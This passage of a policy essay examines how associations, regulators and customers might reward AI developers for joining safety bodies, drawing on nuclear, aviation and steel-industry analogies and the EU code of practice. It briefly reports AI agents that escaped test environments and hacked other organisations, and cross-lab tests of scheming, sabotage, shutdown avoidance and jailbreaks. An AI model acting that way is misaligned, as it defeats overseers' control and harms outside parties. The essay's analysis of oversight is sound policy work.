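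An excluded company could find substitutes for some of this information. A large developer can pay people to attack its own models, and outsiders publish some comparisons. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, reports how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four leading models. Developers also work together directly. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly evaluated their public models in 2025, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Signs of copying are harder to replace, because only the other developers can see which accounts are sending them suspicious requests, but an excluded company could try to arrange a private exchange with one of those developers.

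Those same warnings are also the hardest to withhold safely. In the example of three developers, suppose two share warnings and exclude the third. The pair has a 75 per cent chance of spotting the copier, and the third developer has a 50 per cent chance. The copier now fails only if both the pair and the third developer spot it, so its chance of success rises from 12.5 to 62.5 per cent. By punishing their rival, the two members would make it easier for someone to copy a model as good as their own. Excluding a company with a much weaker model would harm them less, but nobody would have much reason to copy that model.

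The Frontier Model Forum plans a trial of voluntary information sharing with companies that are not members, starting with other frontier developers. Including them makes sense if their weak points endanger everyone. But it would also reduce what a company loses by staying out, unless the Forum asked for something in return, such as a minimum contribution.

Membership brings a modest benefit, but that may be enough to keep developers in the Forum because it asks little of them beyond fees and doesn't inspect them. The benefit might not be enough if the Forum began sending rivals' engineers into members' laboratories. A developer that objected could leave, lose the jailbreak reports and warnings about attempts to copy models, and otherwise operate outside the Forum much as SpaceXAI does now.

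## Legal protection, lighter oversight and purchasing preference for AI developers

Governments and large customers could give AI developers a stronger reason to join an association and accept its inspections than jailbreak reports do, because they control things an association cannot provide, such as permission to sell a model. The NRC already rewards nuclear operators in a similar way by accepting INPO's training accreditation.

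### What governments and customers can offer

A government can presume that members meet the law. Suppose the law requires developers to assess the risks of their models "adequately". A company outside the association has to persuade the regulator that its own method is good enough, while a member only has to show that it follows the association's method. The regulator then needs a reason to doubt that the member meets the law.

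A liability shield protects members from private lawsuits. If a criminal used a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital might sue the developer for failing to take reasonable care. A full shield would defeat the claim if the developer held the right certificate. Under a weaker shield, the certificate would help the developer's case, but the court could still find the developer liable. Either shield is worth less for the worst disasters. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that developers already discount these disasters because they could never pay the damages. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, even if its model does $5 trillion of damage.

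A regulator can also inspect members less often. This saves staff time, but releasing models sooner may matter more. If a company has annual revenue of $50 billion and a new model would raise that by 10 per cent, each month of delay costs it about $400 million.

Customers can favor members by buying only from them or by giving them extra credit when comparing bids. This doesn't need a new law, but it needs customers large enough for a developer to care about.

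Like training accreditation, all four are fairly safe to withhold. A developer that loses its liability shield, for example, has more reason to be careful.

### What the EU promises companies that sign its code

The European Union has gone furthest in attaching legal benefits to a voluntary commitment by AI developers. Its AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. Every company that provides one in the EU must have a copyright policy, and most must document how the model works. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

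Thirteen independent experts wrote a code of practice on how to meet these duties, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that show compliance in other ways.

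According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories keep to the code. A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and explain how they satisfy the Act, for example through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code's measures. Non-signatories may also get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. If the Commission fines a signatory, it may count commitments made under the code in the company's favour.

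This is weaker than a presumption that the law is met. Following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" under the code's own terms, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The Act reserves the presumption for companies that follow harmonised standards, the official technical standards meant to replace the code eventually. Anyone will be able to follow those standards, so signing the code may matter less once they exist.

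One benefit has already expired. The European Commission promised that in the first year, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission probably gave up little by promising this, since it could not fine anyone until that year was over.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's current list has 21 full signatories, including the French developer Mistral AI and five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI). No leading Chinese developer is on the list.

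Meta, the Forum's other member, refused to sign the code. Corinne Khayat, a French lawyer, dates Meta's announcement to 18 July 2025, eight days after the code came out. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

Allowing companies to sign one chapter probably brought xAI in, but it also lets a developer give up only the benefits it values least. A signatory can also withdraw at any time. Eight of the 28 names on an earlier European Commission list have since disappeared, and one new company has joined. It is unclear why the eight left, but none was a leading developer.

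### Whether refusing has cost anything

Before enforcement began, some observers expected non-signatories to suffer. A speaker on a Tech Policy Press podcast warned that refusing to sign would be "putting a target on your back". Lawyers at William Fry, quoted in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, questioned how voluntary the code was.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

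According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions. *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published by the news site Euractiv, describes requests about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients when she spoke to Euractiv. Meta may have received more requests than its competitors, but nobody outside the Commission and the companies can tell.

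The companies publicly under scrutiny are signatories. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. Formal investigations could begin in December, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission may make little progress because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these tests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

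Four months into enforcement, there is no public evidence that refusing to sign has disadvantaged Meta. That does not show that signing is useless, since the Commission would presumably have looked into these incidents whether or not the companies had signed, and their signatures could still reduce a fine. A similar incident at a company that had refused to sign would be a better test. The Commission could also publish the average number of requests it sends to signatories and to non-signatories, without naming any company.

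Even if the Commission does everything it has promised, the reward looks small for a very large company. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company that refuses to sign must employ 50 more lawyers and engineers at $400,000 each, or $20 million a year. If its turnover is $200 billion, its maximum fine is $6 billion. With a 5 per cent chance of that fine each year, and a discount of one-tenth for signatories, signing saves another $30 million a year on average. The company could easily spend more than the combined $50 million a year to avoid changing how it collects training data. A small developer would find the extra staff much harder to afford.

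### From federal oversight to voluntary promises in Washington

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA's members pay for it, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it and approves its rules.

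*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes a body to which developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release. The body would test the models for deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

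That would be by far the largest reward of any proposal here, since a company outside the body would lose the American market. FINRA already has this power over stockbrokers. Every brokerage firm must belong to it to trade, and FINRA can suspend or permanently bar a firm, though the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. Thomas wants Congress to give the Frontier Model Forum a similar role under a new agency. If a model scored too high on a test of biological risk, the Forum could block its release until the developer had done more safety work.

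Such a body would have little in common with a voluntary club. Developers would tolerate inspections because the law required them, and jailbreak reports would have little influence on their decision.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a body with government oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to Stan. The companies decided to go ahead without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

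The new body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its founders modeled it on FINRA, whose power comes from a legal requirement to join, but no law would require anyone to join the new body. They have not announced any reward for members or explained how the body would punish a company that broke its rules.

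President Trump took a lighter approach. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

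In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December each must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

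The accord offers its signatories nothing specific in return. They may hope it will persuade Washington not to pass stricter laws, but every American developer would benefit from that. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, would escape a new law just as Google would. Olson's account of free riding applies here too, although a president can pressure a company in ways that a trade association cannot.

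A more predictable release process might be a stronger incentive. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models without specifying its criteria. If that is right, a company might accept a lot of scrutiny in exchange for a clear test and a fixed deadline.

### Private certification in Congress and the states

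Other American proposals rely on private auditors, which their supporters call independent verification organisations. The government sets the required results and licenses several organisations, which compete to certify that developers achieve them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Supporters argue that private auditors understand the technology better than officials and can update their standards faster.

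The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors that report to federal officials, according to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Developers would have to comply with a requirement like this even if they were offered no benefits in return.

California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from tort liability, which covers lawsuits over harm such as injury or property damage, if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation. The bill failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut has enacted a milder version as a multi-year pilot. The state can approve up to five organisations, and their certificates will help developers in court but won't fully protect them.

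| Initiative | Reward for taking part | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | None at first, then permission to deploy models in the United States | The plan for federal oversight has stalled |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | None announced | Its founders hope to launch it by early 2027 |
| White House Accord | None specified | Six companies have signed, and their first deadline is 31 December |
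| FRONTIER Act | None, because the largest developers would have to comply | A bill in the House |
| California's SB 813 | A shield from tort liability | Failed |
| Connecticut's pilot | Help in defending a lawsuit | Enacted in spring 2026 |

Connecticut's pilot is the only one of the six that gives developers a legal reward under an enacted law, though the reward may be modest. A leading developer sells its models in every state, so a certificate that helps in Connecticut's courts covers only a small part of its legal risk. The pilot could still produce useful evidence if certified companies settled cases for less or paid less for insurance.

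### Airlines that buy only from audited partners

Aviation shows how customers can make a private safety audit hard to avoid. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA). Auditors examine how an airline manages safety, including how it trains crews, maintains aircraft and handles cargo. The airline must fix any failures before it can join a public register, and renew its registration regularly.

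IATA requires all its members to be on the register, and other airlines can apply too. The main airline alliances also expect it of their members. Many airlines ask for it before entering a code-share agreement, in which one airline sells seats on another's flights under its own flight number. American airlines have to check the safety of their foreign code-share partners and can use IOSA reports to do so. A few governments have made the audit part of their rules. An airline that fails it can therefore lose passengers its partners would have sent, even if its national regulator still allows it to fly.

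Audited airlines have better safety records. IATA reported that in 2024 airlines on the register had 0.92 accidents per million flights, compared with 1.70 for other airlines. But there were only 46 accidents worldwide that year, so a few more or fewer in either group would have changed the comparison noticeably.

Selection is a more serious problem. Airlines on the register tend to be larger and richer, and many fly newer aircraft between well-equipped airports, so they would probably have fewer accidents than other airlines even without the audit. An airline that expects to fail may never apply, which also makes the audited group look safer. The audit may well help, because it forces airlines to correct specific faults, but the gap in accident rates doesn't measure how much. A better study would follow airlines in countries that made the audit compulsory, where weak airlines could not avoid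 it, though those governments might have tightened their own inspections at the same time.

No comparable purchasing rule for AI appears to exist. Governments do not appear to give preference to members of the Frontier Model Forum, signatories of the EU code or companies that signed the White House Accord. Companies that build products on someone else's model need documentation from its developer, and the EU code includes a standard form for this. But the AI Act generally requires non-signatories to provide that documentation too, so buyers gain little by insisting that a developer sign the code.

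Cloud companies are the closest equivalent to an airline's code-share partners. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell other developers' models through their cloud services, and they could refuse to carry a model whose developer had not passed an audit. That would put pressure on most developers. But all three also make their own models and belong to the Forum, so a developer they turned away could accuse them of an illegal boycott. A government buyer would face less legal risk, since it doesn't compete with its suppliers.

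### Capture, entry barriers and paid auditors

Critics worry that a body funded and partly run by AI companies will write rules that suit those companies, a problem known as capture. Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. An AI body might also have only a dozen members, so each would have far more influence than one of FINRA's roughly 3,000 brokerage firms.

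Thomas replies that any regulator can be captured, and that AI companies already shape policy through private lobbying. An industry body would at least have to propose its rules in public, with independent directors on its board and a government agency able to overrule it. This is a reasonable defence of a supervised body, but it does not apply to the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, which would have no agency above it. Nguyen and colleagues go further, proposing that the writing of safety standards be funded entirely from outside the industry, while the companies fund shared testing tools.

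Rules can also keep out smaller competitors. A $5 million audit is trivial for a company that spends $10 billion a year, but it would use up a quarter of a start-up's $20 million budget. Thomas thinks this matters little at the frontier, where training a model already costs billions. ARI would have the law cover only developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A $5 million audit would cost those developers at most 5 per cent of what they spent on training that year.

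Exempting start-ups from required certification helps them less when certification brings rewards. An exempt start-up would still lack the liability shield that its certified competitors had, and if hospitals bought only certified models, it would lose those sales too. A government could reduce the harm by offering small companies a cheaper audit suited to the risks of their models.

Thomas's proposed body could suspend a dangerous model, but the developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, can't recall copies already downloaded. A standard that required developers to monitor their users would also exclude many open models, however safe they were. The EU exempts open models from some of its documentation rules, but not if they pose systemic risks. That seems sensible, because a mistake with a powerful open model is harder to undo, but it means the strongest open models may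 struggle to qualify for rewards designed around closed ones.

Under most of these American plans, developers would choose and pay the auditors that certify them. LawAI argues that this gives auditors a reason to be lenient, since a strict one may lose customers to a competitor. An auditor that approved a model just before a disaster would damage its reputation, but the same risk did not stop credit-rating agencies from being too lenient before the 2008 financial crisis.

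ARI would have the government do all the examinations at first. Developers could later choose a private auditor to work alongside the government's examiners. Once enough good auditors existed, each developer would choose one for each area of risk and the government would assign another. A lenient auditor would then risk being contradicted by one that did not depend on the developer for its next contract. LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that overlooked a danger would lose its own money. Thomas doubts that insurers could cover a catastrophe. Even in nuclear power, he notes, private insurers together offer policies of only $500 million.

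The White House Accord has none of these protections so far. Each of the six companies is due to hire its own auditor by the end of the month.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

A company that dislikes an association's terms can also join a different one. The Open Secure AI Alliance began on 27 July 2026 with about two dozen members and had more than 120 just over a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Its members include Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, have contributed security tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined by early August.

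The alliance has proposed a system called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Organisations would confidentially report security incidents, misbehaving AI agents and near misses. The alliance would analyse the reports, warn anyone affected and look for recurring failures. This resembles INPO's handling of operating experience more closely than the Forum's agreement does. CrowdStrike, which has stayed out of the Cyber Threat Alliance, helped to draft the proposal, so a company that declines to join one sharing club may still help build another.

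For a developer outside the Forum, SAFE could increase A, the value of what it can get elsewhere, so the developer would lose less by being excluded. SAFE would be a good substitute for general lessons about securing AI agents, because many of its members use agents, but a poor one for warnings about jailbreaks and copying, at least while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google remain outside it. SAFE was also only a draft in August, and having many members doesn't guarantee that any of them will report their failures.

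Competition between associations could weaken legal rewards as well. Connecticut can approve up to five certifiers, so a developer that fell out with one could try another, as oil companies can choose between two suppliers of capping stacks. A government could prevent this by recognising a single body, as the United States does for stockbrokers. But a developer that this body treated unfairly would have no alternative, so independent directors and a right of appeal would be much more important.

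## Why the leading AI developers may gain least

The company that knows most benefits least from joining an association that pools knowledge, because it would contribute the most and learn the least. This may be one reason Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stayed out of the Open Secure AI Alliance. Yet the leading developers may be the members such an association most needs, because without them a safety body would have no involvement with the most capable models.

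### An invented example

Suppose four AI developers hold 100, 60, 30 and 10 safety lessons, with no overlap, and agree to share them all. The leader receives 100 lessons from the other three, but its large research staff would have found 60 per cent of them anyway, so it gains only 40. The smallest developer receives 190 lessons and would have found only 10 per cent of them itself, so it gains 171.

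Sharing can also put a developer at a disadvantage. If a lesson took the leader months to learn, giving it away saves its rivals those months. Suppose a developer loses half as much by contributing a lesson as it gains by receiving a new one. The table shows the results, assuming the two middle developers would have found 40 and 20 per cent of the others' lessons themselves.

| Lessons held | Lessons received | Share it would have found itself | Gain | Cost of contributing | Result |
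|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 60% | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| 60 | 140 | 40% | 84 | 30 | 54 |
| 30 | 170 | 20% | 136 | 15 | 121 |
| 10 | 190 | 10% | 171 | 5 | 166 |

The leader is worse off for joining. It would break even if it lost 0.4 for each lesson it contributed. If it lost nothing by contributing, it would gain 40, which is less than a quarter as much as the smallest developer gains.

If the leader leaves, the pool loses half its lessons, and the smallest developer's gain falls from 171 to 81. The developer with 60 lessons now knows the most. It would receive 40 lessons, gain 24 and lose 30, so it would leave too. The developer with 30 would then gain 8 and lose 15, so it would also leave and the association would end, even though the four developers together would have been 331 better off with it. A real association would probably not collapse so easily, since a developer should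 lose less by sharing a lesson with one rival than with three.

A contribution quota can stop free riding, but it would not help here, because this leader would rather leave than contribute.

### Strong companies and industrial clusters

Economists have studied a similar problem in how companies choose where to build. Companies in the same industry often build near one another to share suppliers, hire trained workers and pick up ideas. Shaver and Flyer (2000), in *Agglomeration economies, firm heterogeneity, and foreign direct investment in the United States*, pointed out that each company also contributes to these benefits. A company with the best technology and staff gains little from its neighbours and suffers when its knowledge and employees move to them. Clusters should therefore attract the weaker companies, which have little to lose. The same adverse selection troubled Responsible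 Care.

Shaver and Flyer tested this on 101 new factories that foreign companies opened in the United States. The companies tended to choose states where their industry was already concentrated, but factories in concentrated areas were less likely to survive under the same owner. Weaker companies choosing those areas could explain this pattern, but so could tougher local competition.

Later studies suggest that the effect depends on who the neighbours are. Mariotti, Mosconi and Piscitello (2019), in *Location and survival of MNEs' subsidiaries*, repeated the test on 90 foreign factories in Italy and did not get the same result; if anything, factories in concentrated areas survived slightly more often. Strong foreign companies avoided those areas only in industries where Italian companies were also strong enough to make good use of whatever leaked. Belderbos, Fukao and colleagues (2022), in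 *Does Industry Agglomeration Attract Productive Firms?*, looked at 883 new factories in Japan. More productive companies were less attracted to clusters if they sold mainly to the Japanese market, where they were more likely to compete with their neighbours, but not if they mainly exported.

Strong companies therefore seem to keep their distance from neighbours that sell to the same customers and can use what they learn. Both conditions hold for the leading AI developers. But the studies of factories probably overstate how reluctant a leading developer would be to join an association, because a member can decide what to report, while a factory owner cannot control what departing workers take with them.

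### When rivals trade what they know

Companies in some competitive industries commonly share know-how by choice. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at 11 American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. Ten of the companies routinely traded technical know-how with others, sometimes including direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

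Von Hippel explains this with a simple model. Let R be what a piece of know-how earns a company when a rival has it too, and ΔR the extra it earns by keeping the know-how to itself. Two companies each know one thing that the other doesn't. If both keep quiet, each earns R + ΔR. If both share, each earns 2R. Sharing is therefore better for both when:

R > ΔR

Each would earn even more, 2R + ΔR, by receiving the other's know-how and giving none. Trading lasts because the companies deal with each other repeatedly and stop helping any company that doesn't help them.

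The model assumes that both companies have the same number of lessons to share. If the leader instead has m lessons and its rival has n, the leader gains nR and loses mΔR by pooling everything. It benefits overall only if nR > mΔR. A leader with ten times as many lessons as its rival would need R to be more than ten times ΔR.

The minimills avoided this problem by trading favours instead of pooling everything. A manager at Bayou Steel told von Hippel that how much the company exchanged depended on "what the other guy knows". Trading protects the leader, but a company with little to offer learns little, even if it is the most likely to have an accident.

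The eleventh company, Quanex, did not trade at all. It said that its real competitors were makers of specialty steel and that it had nothing to learn from the minimills, though some of them disagreed. Its reasoning resembles the leader's in the example. But Nucor and Chaparral, which had the most ambitious development programmes of the 11, did trade, though they tried to keep some control over their own innovations. So a technical lead did not rule out sharing. The evidence is limited to a few telephone interviews, in which companies described their own behaviour.

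The value of secrecy also changes over time. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they freely exchanged most know-how with rivals, but stopped when a competition for an important government contract was approaching and started again once the government had awarded it. AI developers might become less willing to share in the weeks before a major release, which is also when a warning about a flaw could be most useful.

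### What a leader could afford to share

Members of an association of AI developers would not have to pool all their knowledge, and some kinds have a much better ratio of R to ΔR than others.

| What members could pool | What the leader gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of an attack | Warnings about attackers it has not yet seen | Very little |
| Lessons from incidents | Examples of failures it has not yet had | Some embarrassment, and perhaps details of its systems |
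| Evaluation methods | Tests that its own staff did not think of | Some of the work that went into its own tests |
| Safety research that also improves products | New techniques, if its rivals have good ones | Possibly a large commercial advantage |

Signs of an attack are the easiest information to share, because keeping them secret earns a developer almost nothing. For example, a developer doesn't attract customers by knowing which payment card a group of suspicious accounts used.

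Lessons from incidents vary more in how much they reveal about a company. Advice to check that a test system cannot reach the internet reveals nothing, but an explanation of how a model reached it might reveal how the company trains its agents and what they can do. The company could often leave out such details, but the lesson may then be too vague for anyone to act on.

A test for dangerous abilities is also fairly safe to share, since finding out that a model can help with a cyberattack doesn't make it a better product. A test of whether a model follows complicated instructions is more sensitive, because a rival could use the results to guide its training and make its model more useful as well as safer.

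Research that improves both safety and products is the hardest to share. Suppose a developer finds a way to keep an AI agent from straying outside its assigned task. Businesses would pay more for such an agent, so the developer has a good reason to keep the method to itself. Yet sharing this kind of research may do the most to make other companies' models safer.

In the example, the leader can gain from membership if members leave out their most sensitive lessons. Its cost of 0.5 per lesson could be an average, with 80 of its lessons costing 0.1 each and the other 20, which improve its products, costing 2.1 each. If every member holds back the most sensitive fifth of its lessons, the leader receives 80, of which 32 are new to it, and its costs fall to 8. It is then 24 better off instead of 10 worse off. The smallest developer still gains 136 if its costs follow the same pattern.

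### Nuclear utilities before and after competition

These problems rarely arose for INPO in its early years, when most American utilities sold electricity in their own territories at prices that regulators set. A utility that told another how to fix a pump lost no customers, so ΔR was close to zero. Von Hippel found that electric and gas utilities shared know-how extensively, and suggested that they did so because they were not rivals.

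That changed in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers, which had to sell their electricity at market prices. If competition discourages sharing, sharing should have declined afterward.

In 2001 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Regulatory Challenges Arising from Competition in Electricity Markets* listed "less co-operation among operators" among the possible effects of competition. Utilities had already begun to withdraw from joint research. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, also from 2001, they cut their contributions to EPRI, the industry's research institute, by almost a third between 1994 and 1996. In a government survey of 80 utilities, 12 had left EPRI in those years. Utilities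 were cutting research in general, but they cut their contributions to EPRI faster, and many moved money into private research that could give them an edge.

Nuclear research seems to have suffered less. According to the NRC's study, this was because utilities saw research on nuclear safety as good for the whole industry rather than as a competitive advantage. This fits the idea that companies facing competition keep sharing what protects them all but stop sharing what might help a rival. But the study was published while owners were still selling plants, so it doesn't cover what happened later.

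There seems to be no good measure of how much plants shared through INPO before and after the sales. Every operator stayed a member, and Constellation, which sells power in competitive markets, still lends its managers to WANO. But an operator can stay a member while writing less informative reports.

Researchers know more about safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared plants that utilities sold with plants that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. Safety at the sold plants did not get worse and may have improved. They had fewer fires, fewer unplanned changes in power and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity. Hausman suggests that the new owners managed their plants better because a shutdown cost them all the profit on the electricity they would have sold, whereas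 a regulated utility could recover many of its costs from customers.

The improvement may be smaller than it looked. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. That effect was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman also warned that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and that the result depends on a regulator strong enough to close unsafe plants.

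Neither paper found that competition made plants less safe, which is mildly encouraging, but safety could have held up for other reasons even if companies shared less. Reactors also compete only fairly weakly with one another. A nuclear plant is cheap to run once built, so it can usually sell all its electricity even if a neighbouring plant becomes more reliable. Its main rivals are coal and gas plants. In August 2025, 55 of the 94 American reactors were still in markets with regulated prices, according to Exchange Monitor (2025). AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, so they have much stronger reasons to keep useful knowledge from one another.

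### Why a leader might still want to share

The example leaves out several things that could make the association more attractive to a leader.

The calculation gives no value to a lesson that the leader would eventually have found anyway, but getting it early can matter a great deal. Attackers move between companies and may try a new method on a small developer before using it on a large one. If receiving each of the 60 lessons early is worth 0.2 to the leader, that adds 12 and turns its loss of 10 into a gain of 2. The Forum's members already share signs of distillation for much the same reason.

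Leaders also suffer when a weaker company has an accident. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Oil Spill Commission wrote that an industry's reputation and perhaps its viability "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members" (quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*). If a small AI developer's model helped someone carry out a serious attack, governments would probably restrict the leaders too.

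This gives a leader good reason to share its lessons but little reason to fear exclusion, because it benefits from its rivals' safety whether or not it belongs to the association, and it could send them its lessons directly. It may also doubt that the weaker companies are the main danger. The AI agents that prompted the European Commission's inquiries this autumn came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the most capable models may well fail in new ways before others do.

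Another reply is that a company can have the best model and still overlook a fault that another company's tests would catch. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They published their results at the same time that August.

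The tests put the models in made-up situations to see whether they would help with misuse, flatter users who were wrong, sabotage work or try to avoid being shut down. No model seemed seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Anthropic found that o3 behaved most reliably of the OpenAI models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

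OpenAI's results were mixed. Anthropic's models did very well on tests of instruction hierarchy, which check whether a model prioritises conflicting instructions correctly, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. In extreme scenarios designed to bring out scheming, the models' average scheming rate was below 25 per cent. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had both the highest and the lowest rates.

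VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found reasoning models more resistant to jailbreaks than general chat models. It counts o4-mini among the resistant models, although Anthropic had found o4-mini fairly willing to help with misuse. These results may be compatible, because a model can resist trick wording and still agree to a plainly worded harmful request. A company that ran only one of these tests would learn only part of how the model handles harmful requests.

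The exercise shows that two leading developers can test each other's models without revealing how they built them. How much either learned is harder to judge, because nobody knows which faults each developer's own staff would have found anyway. The models were already public, which made the exchange less risky than testing unreleased ones.

The exchange is also only weak support for a broad association. OpenAI and Anthropic had roughly equal amounts to offer, as von Hippel's model assumes, and they arranged it between themselves. A developer with far fewer researchers might have less to offer, although an unusual test from a small company could still find something both leaders had missed.

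### Making membership worthwhile for the leader

The association in the example creates enough value for its other members to compensate the leader. Suppose a developer that receives a new lesson pays 0.2 to the developer that contributed it. The leader's lessons are new to other members 230 times in all, so it earns 46, and it pays 8 for the 40 new lessons it receives. Its result rises from minus 10 to plus 28. The smallest developer is still 135 better off.

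Somebody would have to decide which lessons were new. To avoid paying, a member could say it already knew a lesson, and to earn more, it could split one lesson into five. The Cyber Threat Alliance's scoring system deals with a similar problem, but it mostly scores technical data in a standard format. A report on why an AI agent misbehaved would be much harder to price.

Lower dues for large contributors would be simpler. INPO does roughly the opposite, charging companies more if they have more sites and reactors. That is reasonable when a company with more reactors also gets more inspections and help. If an AI association set its dues by revenue, the leading developer might pay the most as well as supply the most knowledge.

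An association could also have tiers. Every member would get urgent warnings, while detailed research would go only to members that contributed research of similar value. A leader would then know it was getting something worthwhile in return for its most sensitive work. But the leader in the original example gains 0.4 from an average lesson it receives and loses 0.5 from one it contributes, so even a one-for-one swap would leave it worse off unless its partners' lessons were better than average or it lost less by sharing its own.

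Tiers would also give the most to the companies that already know the most. The smallest developer, which would gain the most from the full pool, would get little more than the warnings. And if the three largest developers shared research only with one another, a smaller competitor might complain that they were using safety as an excuse to shut it out.

The association could instead offer the leading developer something it can't produce itself, such as an independent certificate, which a government might reward with lighter oversight. The developer can already write its own tests and study its own incidents. To attract the leader, the benefit should also be worth more to larger companies. An earlier release date would meet this condition, but savings on paperwork would not.

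## Whether withholding safety information from non-members makes the world less safe

An association can use a benefit to discipline a developer only if it is willing to withhold that benefit. If the benefit is a safety lesson, a developer denied it may have an accident the lesson would have prevented, and most of the victims may have no connection to the developer or the association. INPO faces the same problem, although a nuclear operator outside it could still read the NRC's public event reports. AI developers have no public archive as detailed, so a developer shut out of the association could miss more.

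### The case for openness

The developers that most need an association's lessons may be outside it. Some will have stayed out because they don't want inspections, and others because their safety reviews are too weak to qualify. There is little evidence yet that outsiders are less careful, since this year's best-known failures happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, both members of the Frontier Model Forum. But an association has never inspected the companies outside it, so it can't assume they are safe.

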